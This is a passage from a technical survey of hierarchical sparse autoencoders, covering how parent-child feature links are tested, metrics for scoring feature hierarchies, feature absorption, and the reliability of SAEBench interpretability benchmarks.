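The effect doesn't depend on using the difference between averages. In the gated case, a probe that separates the two groups by the widest possible margin also points halfway between p and c. It gives a true parent a score of 0, so it would accept the unrelated parent and reject the true one.

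For a true pair, the gate changes few labels if the parent fires reliably, because the child's concept appears only where the parent is already active. So the gate most helps pairs that don't belong together.

The gated feature combines two independent concepts, p and c. Hierarchical SAEs are supposed to avoid this kind of composition, and it wouldn't help someone who wants to know how a model organises its concepts. One could still call p the correct parent, because "p together with c" is a special case of p.

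It's unclear how much this matters in practice. The PCA feature and the time feature were both parents in Tree SAEs, and both ranked low for their unrelated children, so the gate doesn't make every bad pair pass. In those cases the parent may have fired on nearly all of the child's tokens anyway, leaving the gate little to change.

### Parents that have no children

The choice of parents may also favour the Tree SAE. The more frequent half of a 24,576-feature dictionary has 12,288 features, but the first layer of the two-layer Tree SAE has only 6,144. At least half of the frequent features must therefore be in the second layer, where no feature can have children. These features add no pairs to the Tree SAE's score, so they can't lower it. The same is true when MCS picks the children, because it returns only as many children as the tree has stored.

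A flat dictionary doesn't show which features have no children. Its more frequent half may include features as narrow as "Monday", and a search that always returns the best matches will pair them with children anyway. Most of those pairs should fail the test, so some of the gap between the designs could come from searching the flat SAEs for pairs that don't exist.

The number of children per parent also matters, because pairs with lower coverage in the TopK SAEs met the reconstruction condition less often, so longer lists of candidate children lower the average. The two-layer Tree SAE has at most three children per first-layer feature on average, and a comparison with a flat SAE should use lists of the same length.

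A tree can also score well while leaving out real pairs, because the test measures only how reliable the proposed links are. For example, a Tree SAE could link only the easiest pairs and attach everything else to the root.

### Controls that would make the comparison fairer

Several additions would show how much of the Tree SAE's lead comes from better pairs:

- Replace each parent with a random feature that fires about as often, and measure how many of these pairs pass. This would show whether frequent features tend to match many probes.
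- Train the probes for Tree SAEs on the child's activation before the gate. If the pass rate drops sharply, the gate was helping the test.
- Gate each child with a randomly chosen parent of similar frequency after training, then train a new probe. This would measure how often the gate makes an unrelated parent pass.
- Draw the Matryoshka parents from its first group, which has the same size as the Tree SAE's first layer, and take equally long lists of children.
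- Choose the best version of MCS separately for each design, using different parents from those in the final test.

Labels from outside the SAE would help most. A probe for "Monday" could learn from every occurrence of the word, as the first-letter probes learn from spelling, so neither the gate nor the child's mistakes could affect its direction. Such labels exist only for some concepts, so this would have to be a smaller test alongside the main one.

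The results also come from one layer of one small language model. The forest HSAE's parents and children agreed far less often in Qwen3-4B than in Gemma 2 2B, so the pair test is worth repeating on other models before relying on the size of the Tree SAE's lead.

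## Scoring a whole hierarchy

The top-five test uses decoder vectors to evaluate one parent-child pair at a time. It doesn't show whether a parent's children belong together, or whether the parent keeps firing strongly when its children do. Grandien and colleagues propose seven requirements for a hierarchy of features, with a score for each, and apply them to six types of SAE trained on image encodings. HiPACE, a protocol published in September 2026, starts from WordNet categories instead and measures how a dictionary represents them.

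### Requirements for features and links

Grandien and colleagues call two features parent and child if the parent represents a more general property and the child a more specific one within its scope. For example, "sport" is a parent of "tennis", and "tennis" is a parent of "tennis racket", even though a racket isn't a kind of tennis. A feature can have several parents.

The most basic requirement is interpretability, meaning that people can understand each feature. As a rough stand-in, the researchers use a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are:

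s_m = Σ ãᵢãⱼ·sim(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ ãᵢãⱼ

Both sums run over pairs of images. Here ã is the feature's activation rescaled to between 0 and 1, e is the image's embedding, and sim is cosine similarity. A feature that fires only on tennis rackets should score higher than one that fires on unrelated images.

Two requirements concern the links between features. The first, hierarchical abstractness, is that a child must be more specific than its parent. A link scores 1 if s_m(parent) < s_m(child) and 0 otherwise, so random links would average 0.5. This scoring relies on the assumption that images of a more specific concept look more alike. For example, "tennis" covers courts, players and balls, so its images should vary more than those of "tennis racket".

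Sibling similarity measures how much a parent's children have in common. For each child, the researchers take the 20 images that activate it most and average their embeddings, weighted by activation. The score is the mean cosine similarity between these averages across all pairs of siblings. Siblings such as "tennis racket" and "tennis serve" should be more similar than two random features.

### Requirements for firing together

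The other four requirements depend on which features fire on each image, and how strongly. Suppose a "tennis" feature and its two children have these activations on six images:

| Image | "Tennis" | "Tennis racket" | "Tennis serve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Writing a_p for the parent's activation, a_c for a child's and P for a share of images, the four scores are:

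| Requirement | Score | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation implication | P(a_p > 0, given a_c > 0) | 3/4 for "racket", 1 for "serve" |
| Activation dominance | P(a_p ≥ a_c, given that both fire) | 2/3 for "racket", 1 for "serve" |
| Frequent refinement | P(at least one child fires, given a_p > 0) | 4/5 |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between a_p and the highest a_c, on images where a child fires | −0.9 |

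A graph's overall score on each metric is an average. The average is over links for abstractness, activation implication (another name for activation coverage) and dominance, and over parents for sibling similarity, refinement and correlation.

A good hierarchy needn't score 1 on everything. An image can show tennis in a general way without matching any of the listed children. A child can also reasonably fire more strongly than its parent. Grandien and colleagues give the example of a model that has higher confidence that an image shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. They therefore expect dominance to hold on average but not on every image.

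None of the seven scores uses decoder vectors, so they would not show whether a parent adds anything in its child's direction, which the top-five test checks.

### Soft absorption

In ordinary absorption, the parent does not fire when the child does, as on image 6. Images 2, 3 and 5 show what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, where both features fire, but "tennis" weakens from 5 to 4 to 2 as "tennis racket" strengthens from 1 to 3 to 4. Coverage is perfect on those three images, so only dominance and correlation reveal the problem.

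Chanin and colleagues describe a path between faithful and absorbed SAEs that shows how this can happen. Partway along it, the parent's encoder row is p − δc. On an input ap + bc, the parent feature fires at a − δb. If a is 1 and δ is 0.5, it fires at 0.75 when b is 0.5, at 0.5 when b is 1, and not at all once b reaches 2. Ordinary absorption occurs when the child is strong enough to push the parent's score to zero.

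Chanin and colleagues described soft absorption in artificial data, calling it "partial absorption", before Grandien and colleagues presented it as newly identified. In the artificial data, the parent feature fired weakly alongside the child, and it stopped firing when the parent concept's strength fell from 1 to 0.75. Grandien and colleagues added a way to look for the effect without knowing the true concepts.

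A low correlation can have other causes, though. Grandien and colleagues centre and normalise the embeddings before training. If this gives every embedding the same length, a larger child component limits how large the parent component can be. For an input of length one, raising the component of c from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the maximum component of p from 0.8 to 0.6. The parent's activation would then tend to fall as the child's rises, even in a faithful SAE.

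A high correlation isn't proof of a faithful parent either. Peng and colleagues use an identity that changes how strongly two features fire without changing when they fire:

ap + bc = (a + tb)p + b(c − tp)

When t = 1, the parent has activation a + b instead of a, and the child's decoder vector subtracts the excess. The parent's activation is always at least as large as the child's and tends to rise with it. Dominance and correlation therefore improve, but the parent's activation no longer measures how much of the parent concept is present.

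### Building a graph from a list of features

The study covers a flat TopK SAE, both kinds of Matryoshka SAE (nested dictionaries and nested sparsity), EWG-SAE, MP-SAE and the expert H-SAE. Grandien and colleagues trained each on encodings of images from CC3M, a large collection of captioned pictures. For CLIP and DINOv2, each encoding describes a whole image. For Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images, they used activations at layer 26 of 35, where 280 activations represent each image. Every SAE had about 6,144 features, and they kept the 64 strongest on each input before computing any score. They trained three copies of each SAE from different random starts.

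Only the expert H-SAE stores its links. For the others, Grandien and colleagues built a graph with a rule from *CFM*, which weights coverage by the strength of the child:

C = (sum of a_c where both features fire) / (sum of a_c wherever the child fires)

They linked a pair if C was at least 0.9. The pair in the tennis example would not be linked. "Tennis racket" has a coverage of 0.75, but C is only (1 + 3 + 4)/13 = 0.62, because the parent doesn't fire when the child fires most strongly.

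The rest of the procedure removes noise:

1. Before linking, discard features that fire on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 inputs set aside for building the graph.
2. Remove top-level features with fewer than five descendants, along with any descendants that have no other place in the graph.
3. Remove features with more than about 300 children (5% of the dictionary), which are often active almost everywhere and have no clear meaning.
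4. Delete a direct link from grandparent to grandchild if the path through the parent already connects them.

They then computed the scores on separate images.

This procedure controls activation implication in advance, so a high score on that requirement is weak evidence about the SAE. It also has a weakness that *CFM* warns about. "Field" and "cow" often fire together across whole images because cows stand in fields, so the rule may make one the parent of the other. *CFM* avoids much of this by measuring small patches of an image. Grandien and colleagues do so only for Gemma.

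### What the graphs contained

The table shows the average graph for each type of SAE on CLIP.

| SAE | Features in the graph | Parents | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

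The flat SAE did surprisingly well. About a third of its features ended up in the graph, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. But parents and children had inconsistent activation strengths, and a parent often fired without any of its children.

Peng and colleagues also found extensive hierarchies in flat SAEs, using much larger dictionaries of text features. They compared features with known hierarchies of word prefixes, cities and biological species. On average, the best match at every level of each hierarchy came from SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features. In one of the largest SAEs, they identified 114,762 parent-child pairs from which features fired together, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Grandien and colleagues used only 6,144 features, so their results may understate how much hierarchy a flat dictionary can contain.

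The number of active features also matters. Zhang and colleagues, who studied concepts as sets of inputs, found that coverage between first letters and two-letter prefixes rose from 0.41 at an L0 of 40 to 0.91 at an L0 of 160 in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features. Grandien and colleagues compared all their SAEs at one sparsity level, so their results don't show how much of the poor co-activation would disappear if more features could be active. They do suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent activations.

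EWG-SAE was no better than the flat SAE and often slightly worse. The nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE had more consistent activations, but its features were so general that parents and children hardly differed in specificity. Its average monosemanticity score on CLIP was 0.455, compared with 0.616 for the flat SAE. The same design sharply reduced absorption on the first-letter task, so less absorption doesn't guarantee a clearer hierarchy.

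### The deeper graph and its duplicates

Nested sparsity produced the largest graph of those the researchers had to build, with a third of its features at level 3 or deeper on CLIP. Its parents also fired with their children more often. One branch started with birds and divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, though it also placed angels among the birds. Another put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". The shared word seems to have brought these images together because CLIP learned from captions.

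Much of the extra depth may come from near-duplicates. About 1,700 features in this graph, roughly half of the total, had a sibling that fired on more than half of the images where either of the two fired. Most of these features were below the top level. Specificity differed clearly between levels 1 and 2 but only slightly further down. Two similar features can easily pass the 0.9 threshold, so duplicates could lengthen a chain and raise refinement frequency without adding finer concepts.

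The nested-sparsity graph's advantage in depth was also smaller on DINOv2 than on Gemma. On DINOv2, 16% of the nested-sparsity graph was at level 3 or deeper, compared with 12% of the flat SAE's graph. On Gemma, the shares were 20% and 3%.

The designs compared in broadly the same way on all three image models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the weaknesses mainly to how people train SAEs. There is separate evidence that at least one of the models, DINOv2, represents a hierarchy. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on its layers and found that the features reflected ImageNet's hierarchy of object categories, especially in later layers (*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*).

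Soft absorption appeared in every design that had a graph. The average correlation between parents and their strongest active children was above zero, but the correlation was negative in many individual families.

### Why MP-SAE had no graph

MP-SAE was the best design at recovering a small artificial tree, but the procedure produced no graph for it on CLIP. Grandien and colleagues think the encoder is the cause, because it subtracts each chosen feature, which makes similar features less likely to fire on the same input. On Gemma, two of the three copies produced a graph, and each graph had a single parent.

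Replacing the rule with masked cosine similarity linked 504 features on CLIP, but the links made little sense. Parents fired only 12% of the time their children did, and the child was the more specific feature in only 3% of links. Yet when both features fired, the parent was at least as strong 94% of the time. A hierarchy can therefore have a high dominance score and still do badly on almost every other measure.

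### The expert H-SAE on images and on text

Parents and children in the expert H-SAE co-activate by design, but its abstractness score was close to zero, much worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. By this measure, parents were nearly always more specific than their children.

The examples suggest that the children were incoherent rather than truly more general. One parent fired on images of the environment and pollution, and another on kitchens and living rooms. The images that most activated their children had no obvious theme.

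The baseline for sibling similarity also suggests that H-SAE features are less coherent. On CLIP, the average images of two random H-SAE features had a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.58 to 0.65 for the other designs. Averaging unrelated pictures gives something close to the average of the whole collection, so the average images of incoherent features look alike.

This seems to contradict Muchane and colleagues, whose text examples include sensible children such as "divorce" under "marriage", but the two H-SAEs differ greatly in scale. Both activate 32 parents per input, out of 361 in the image version and about 16,000 in the text version. The average parent therefore fires on 9% of inputs in the image version and 0.2% in the text version. A feature that fires on 9% of images has to be very general, and 16 children are few for everything it covers.

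Differences in training may also have contributed. On CLIP and DINOv2, the H-SAE made 100 passes through the data in batches of 32,512, while the other SAEs made 30 passes in batches of 1,024, so the H-SAE got about a tenth as many updates. Its child features are the most likely to be undertrained because they fire rarely.

However, the text examples were selected, so a dictionary with many incoherent children could have produced them too. The image study is better evidence about the average child, but only in a small H-SAE. Scoring the large text H-SAE the same way would show whether the difference comes from scale or from the choice of examples.

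### What the scores can support

Grandien and colleagues checked the structural scores against ImageNet's own hierarchy, using class labels in place of features. The child was more specific than its parent in 94% of links, and siblings had an average similarity of 0.86. This is good support for using the scores on visual categories, but it doesn't validate them for activation strength, because an image either belongs to a class or doesn't.

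Changing the 0.9 threshold or skipping the clean-up steps also left the comparison between designs fairly stable. But all the graphs except the expert H-SAE's still depended on which features fired together, and a different way of finding links might suit some designs better.

The study didn't include the forest HSAE or the Tree SAE. Children in the forest HSAE often fire without their parents, so many of its stored links would probably fall below the threshold used for the other designs. The Tree SAE's gate guarantees a score of 1 on activation implication but doesn't rule out soft absorption.

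Refinement could be a weakness of the Tree SAE. In the sparsest two-layer version that Cao and colleagues trained, about 6 second-layer features are active alongside 26 in the first layer, so at most about 6 of those 26 can have an active child. Refinement would be infrequent unless most of the other active first-layer features have no children.

### When one shared direction replaces several children

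HiPACE is by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one that treated concepts as sets of inputs. They ask when an SAE should represent a family of concepts, such as fruits, by its shared direction alone. They call this "absorption", but here the parent replaces the children, whereas the term usually means that the children take over from the parent.

In their model, each child's direction is a shared parent direction v plus a refinement of its own, αrᵢ. The vectors v and rᵢ all have length one and are orthogonal, so α sets how distinctive the children are. If k children are present at once, the input is

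x = kv + α(r₁ + … + rₖ)

The SAE pays the squared reconstruction error plus a cost λ for every active feature. It can represent x in two ways:

- With one feature per child, it reconstructs x exactly and pays λk.
- With only the parent feature, firing at k, it misses every refinement. The error is α²k, and the total cost is α²k + λ.

The costs are equal when λk = α²k + λ, which gives the boundary

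λ = α²k/(k − 1)

Above this value, the parent alone has the lower score. For k = 4 and α² = 0.25, the boundary is 0.25 × 4/3, or about 0.33. The table compares the scores on either side of this boundary and includes a dictionary with both the parent and the refinements.

| λ | Four child features | Parent alone | Parent and four refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
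| 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 2.00 |

The last column is the faithful hierarchy that hierarchical SAEs are meant to learn. Its loss is always λ higher than the loss from using four child features, so minimizing this objective never selects it. Zhang and colleagues also considered a parent with only some of the refinements. This can have a lower loss than one of the two pure strategies, but never lower than both at the same λ.

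The boundary depends on several siblings being present together. If k is 1, both strategies use one feature and only the child feature is exact, so using the parent alone is never better. This is mostly the case for days of the week and dog breeds, since a token or an image usually involves only one of them.

Zhang and colleagues predict a lower boundary for Matryoshka SAEs. If the smallest prefix contains v, the only remaining choice is whether each refinement fires. Firing reduces the error by α² and adds λ to the penalty, so the boundary is α², or 0.25 in the example. In this sense, nesting makes absorption more likely. Matryoshka SAEs had much less of the usual kind of absorption on the first-letter task, but that is a different failure, so the two results don't conflict.

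On artificial data, the researchers first compared the losses of the two strategies directly. In all 30 settings, the point at which the parent began to give the lower loss on at least half of the inputs was within 6% of the formula's prediction. This mainly confirms the algebra, since it involves no trained SAE. They then trained TopK SAEs, which have a fixed number of active features instead of a penalty λ. In 12 of 16 settings, the switch between strategies occurred within one active feature of the predicted number. The other four settings all had 16 children, and their SAEs kept a parent feature alongside some refinements.

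### WordNet families in Pythia-160m

The main test on a real model used public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, so its results concern flat dictionaries. Zhang and colleagues took families of nouns from WordNet and measured a "decoder gap" for each:

gap = s_parent − average s_child

Each s measures how well the SAE's decoder vectors match a direction estimated from the model's activations. A large gap means the dictionary represents the family's shared direction better than it represents the family's individual members.

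TopK SAEs have no λ, so the test can only check the order of the families, not whether each one lies above or below its boundary. A family with a high boundary should be harder to collapse and have a smaller gap, so the correlation between boundary and gap should be negative. The researchers chose the exact measure for each layer using one set of families, then applied it unchanged to new ones.

| Families | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
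|---|---|---|
| 50 used to choose the measure | −0.68 | −0.93 |
| New families (75 at layer 6, 41 at layer 11) | −0.61 | −0.91 |

These are rank correlations that control for family size. The relationship was weaker at layer 9, and there was no clear sign of it at layer 3.

They also replaced each family's children with children from other families, keeping the family size the same where possible. None of the 500 regroupings produced a correlation as strong as the real families at either layer (p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 draws). Another measure at layer 11 didn't pass this control (p = 0.108), so the control can reject a measure. These results make it unlikely that an arbitrary grouping of words would produce the correlation. Word frequency and similar spelling could still contribute to it, because the regrouping didn't match families on them.

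The correlations support only part of the formula. A word such as "apple" normally involves one member of its family, so Zhang and colleagues had to replace k with the number of children in the family. They chose the measure using families with 4 to 10 children, so k/(k − 1) varies only from 1.33 to 1.11. Once the analysis controls for family size, nearly all the remaining variation comes from α². The correlations therefore show that closely related families lean more towards a shared direction, which is plausible even if the exact boundary is wrong.

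They developed the decoder gap only after their planned test failed. Before the study, they had committed to measuring how often a family's words shared the same strongest feature. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They traced much of this to family size, since words in a small family are more likely to agree by chance. They fixed the new measure before looking at the second set of families, which makes the later result more convincing. The original test failed again on the larger Pythia-410m, where they haven't yet tried the decoder gap.

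Finally, they added family directions to the model's activations at layer 6 and measured how much more the model favoured the correct category word. The parent direction raised that word's score relative to the alternatives by 0.052, reversing the direction lowered it by 0.047, and random directions had almost no effect. A child direction also raised the score by 0.052. The directions affect the model's output, but this experiment doesn't distinguish the effect of a parent from that of its children.

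## Comparing hierarchical and flat dictionaries on standard benchmarks

A hierarchical SAE could link its features sensibly and still have worse features than a flat SAE. Researchers usually check feature quality with SAEBench, the benchmark suite that also includes the first-letter absorption test. Its other measures test whether features match concepts that people can name, and whether changing a feature has the expected effect. In a May 2026 audit, Chanin found that two of these measures are unreliable and that most of the rest can't distinguish between similar SAEs. Several published results for hierarchical SAEs depend on these measures.

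### What the measures test

Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to identify a concept. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is in French, the test selects the k features that best separate the two answers, trains a classifier on those features alone, and reports the classifier's accuracy. A high score with k = 1 means that a single feature tracks the whole concept, which is difficult if the concept's feature has split or has gaps from absorption. The default version uses five datasets, while a newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes each classifier more carefully.

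Automated interpretability tests whether a short description of a feature is enough to predict when it activates. One language model reads texts that activate the feature and writes the description. A second model uses only the description to predict which new texts activate the feature. By default, the test samples 1,000 features at random.

RAVEL tests whether features can change one fact about something without changing others. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of copying some feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The "cause" score measures how well the edit changes the intended fact, and the "isolation" score measures how well it leaves the others alone. The disentanglement score is the average of the two. (Chanin's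 appendix describes the last two scores the other way round, but only this reading fits the audit's numbers, where 0.706 is the average of 0.676 and 0.736.)

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) takes a classifier with a learned bias, such as telling professors from nurses by gender. It deletes the N features most associated with gender and measures how much of the damage this repairs:

SCR = (accuracy after deletion − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

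All three accuracies are measured on balanced texts. If the biased classifier scores 60%, an unbiased one 90% and the repaired one 72%, SCR is (72 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as four professions. For each class, it deletes the N features whose removal most harms that class's classifier, and computes

TPP = accuracy lost on that class − average accuracy lost on the other classes

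If the "nurse" classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15.

None of these measures uses the links between features, so shuffling the links of a trained forest HSAE would leave all its scores unchanged. The measures can show whether a hierarchical design has harmed or improved the individual features, but not whether its hierarchy is correct.

### How large a difference has to be

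Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Any change in the score therefore came from the test, for instance from the features it sampled or the way it trained its classifiers.

If single scores have standard deviation s, the difference between two of them has standard deviation √2·s. Chanin estimates s from only five runs, which requires a multiplier of 2.78 for 95% confidence instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest difference that two single runs can reliably show is therefore

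Δ = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The table gives this value for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
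| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 features deleted | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP with ten deleted features, a second SAE could score twice as high and the difference would still be unreliable. Averaging several runs makes the comparison more reliable, and with three runs of each SAE, the formula gives a threshold of about 2.3s.

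These thresholds account only for noise in the test. Comparisons between designs are also affected by variation between training runs, which occurs even among SAEs of the same design. To measure this variation, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. The versions used one to four randomly chosen inner prefixes at each training step. For sparse probing with five features, 64% of the variation in scores came from the training run, 26% from how far training had progressed, and only 9% from the version.

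Of the 34 scores in this experiment, seven reliably separated the four versions. Four were basic statistics such as the squared error, two came from sae-probes, and the last was RAVEL disentanglement. The measures also ranked the versions differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.08. The correlation was higher (0.44) when Chanin compared BatchTopK with Matryoshka SAEs, which differ from each other much more than these four versions do.

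Even there, some measures barely separated the designs. For each measure, Chanin divided the spread in scores between SAEs by how much a single SAE's score fluctuated during training. The ratio was 14 for the squared error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated interpretability. The similar interpretability scores that Bussmann and colleagues found for Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs are therefore only weak evidence that the two designs' features are equally easy to explain.

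### Scores during training and with known answers

A useful measure should generally improve as an SAE trains. Chanin followed two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs over 1.5 billion tokens and found that sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement improved. TPP got worse in all four SAEs when the test deleted 50 or more features. SCR got worse in both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting of ten deleted features.

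Chanin takes the declines as evidence against the measures. The decline in SCR at the standard setting might instead reflect a real change in the flat SAEs, because absorption can develop gradually during training and remove parts of their broad features. But SCR with 50 or more deleted features also fell in the Matryoshka SAEs, which are much less prone to absorption.

For a more direct check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, where the true concept directions are known. He also built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for this data. To score each SAE's true quality, he paired its decoder vectors with the true directions, using each vector and direction at most once, and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities to get the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

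Sparse probing agreed fairly well with the MCC, with rank correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 depending on the task and the number of features. But with 16 features, nearly every SAE identified single concepts with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. So the test can be too easy to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones.

With ten features deleted, TPP had a correlation of −0.03, so it was useless on this data. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with ten features deleted but −0.64 with 500 deleted, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with ten deleted, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true concepts, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Across three variants of the data, SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, although each of these figures comes from only five trained SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP.

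This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were the two tests on which Bussmann and colleagues found them well ahead of every flat design. It may also explain why SCR and TPP scores were best at different prefix weights in the study of feature hedging. Matryoshka SAEs' lower absorption rate and better sparse probing results don't depend on either measure.

Chanin also deliberately damaged a real SAE to see which scores would fall. One version had its decoder vectors shuffled among the features, and the other had random weights but the same L0.

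| Measure | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder didn't affect sparse probing or automated interpretability, because both use only the features' activations. A child feature could therefore have the wrong decoder vector, or one that includes its parent's whole direction, without lowering either score. Given the random SAE's scores, 0.74 on sparse probing is not evidence of learned features.

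### The forest HSAE's scores

Luo and colleagues compared each of the forest HSAE's four SAEs with an independently trained flat SAE of the same size. The next table shows the results for the largest pair, with 16,384 features and an L0 of about 51. The last column gives the smallest reliable differences from Chanin's audit for two Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Thresholds not listed in the audit come from the formula above.

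| Measure | Forest HSAE | Flat SAE | Difference | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption (higher is better) | 0.922 | 0.844 | +0.078 | Not in the audit |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.873 | 0.855 | +0.018 | 0.012–0.016 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.869 | 0.861 | +0.008 | 0.012–0.016 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.654 | 0.661 | −0.007 | 0.004–0.012 |
| SCR, 20 features deleted | 0.324 | 0.338 | −0.014 | 0.031–0.043 |

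These thresholds are only a rough guide because they come from different SAEs, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B rather than layer 13. Chanin found that the noise can vary by a factor of about two between SAEs.

The differences in automated interpretability and SCR are well within the noise, and their direction changes with dictionary size. The forest HSAE had the lower interpretability score at 2,048 and 4,096 features and the higher SCR score at 2,048.

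The difference in sparse probing is slightly above both thresholds, but the threshold from the larger Gemma Scope SAE would be 0.035, about twice the difference, if the test had used one feature instead of five. With dictionaries of 4,096 features, the flat SAE did better by 0.006. The thresholds also leave out variation between training runs, which was the main source of variation for this measure among the Matryoshka SAEs. The forest HSAE may have a small advantage in sparse probing, but one result of this size can't establish it.

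On RAVEL, the flat SAE scored slightly higher than the forest HSAE at three dictionary sizes and the same at the fourth. The gaps were largest in the two smallest dictionaries, at 0.018 and 0.027, above both thresholds. Luo and colleagues describe the two designs as comparable overall, but the RAVEL scores are some reason to think the forest HSAE's coarser features are less suitable for editing facts.

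Hierarchical and flat dictionaries differ most clearly on absorption. Luo and colleagues subtract SAEBench's absorption score from 1 so that higher is better. The table below lists the original score (lower is better).

| Dictionary size | Forest HSAE | Flat SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 4,096 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| 8,192 | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| 16,384 | 0.078 | 0.156 |

In the two larger dictionaries, the forest HSAE had about half as much absorption. The audit gives no threshold for this measure, but a difference at both sizes is less likely to be due to chance than a difference at only one. These are also the sizes at which absorption is usually worst.

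Luo and colleagues didn't design the forest HSAE to reduce absorption, but its parent-children loss could explain the improvement. Suppose the coarser SAE has a "starts with S" feature that fires on "short", with a copy of it as a child in the finer SAE. If a "short" feature with a different parent absorbs the first-letter information, the copy stops firing and no longer matches its parent's output, which the loss penalises. If the "short" feature is instead another child of "starts with S", it can supply the missing output itself, so the loss wouldn't penalise the absorption.

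### The Tree SAE against three other designs

Cao and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks on the Tree, Matryoshka, TopK and matching pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs) from their pair test, each with 24,576 features. They measured absorption and splitting with the first-letter task. They measured composition as the average similarity between each feature's decoder vector and that of its most similar neighbour, so a lower value is better.

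| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Absorption and splitting | Tree and Matryoshka SAEs about equal and better than TopK; MP-SAE much worse than TopK |
| Composition | Matryoshka best, Tree slightly behind; TopK worse, MP-SAE worst |
| Automated interpretability | Tree and Matryoshka about equal; TopK slightly lower at an L0 of 80; MP-SAE lowest |
| Reconstruction | MP-SAE best, then Tree, ahead of both Matryoshka and TopK |

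At this size, the Tree SAE's links didn't reduce absorption or splitting below the Matryoshka level. Both designs use the nested loss, but only the Tree SAE has a gate. The results suggest that the nested loss accounts for most of the improvement over TopK, and that the gate's main benefit is in the parent-child pairs.

Small differences in interpretability scores are unreliable here because Cao and colleagues sampled 200 features per SAE rather than 1,000. When Chanin also sampled 200, the score of an unchanged SAE had a standard deviation of 0.010 across three runs. By the formula above, a difference between two single scores would have to be at least 0.04 to be reliable, and probably larger, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

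The composition measure can also penalise overlap that reflects real similarity in the data. "Monday" and "Tuesday" may have similar directions because the days are similar, and MP-SAE specifically allows such overlap. Absorption also raises the measure, since absorbed siblings all contain their parent's direction. A high value therefore doesn't show that features combine independent concepts such as "red" and "triangle".

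The Tree SAE's good reconstruction is surprising because its nested loss and gate restrict which features it can use. Matryoshka SAEs, which also use a nested loss, usually reconstruct somewhat worse than flat ones. The gate might explain the result, since it lets a child's activation depend on both its own score and its parent's, which a flat encoder can't do. Training settings might also explain it. Cao and colleagues applied the auxiliary loss for dead features to the whole dictionary in the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but only to the first layer in the Tree SAE because this improved reconstruction. A comparison with the same setting in all three would show how much the tree contributes.

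With 6,144 features, the Tree SAEs did better than the Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, splitting, composition and interpretability. With 49,152 features, the two designs were about equal, although the four-layer Tree SAE was slightly less interpretable.

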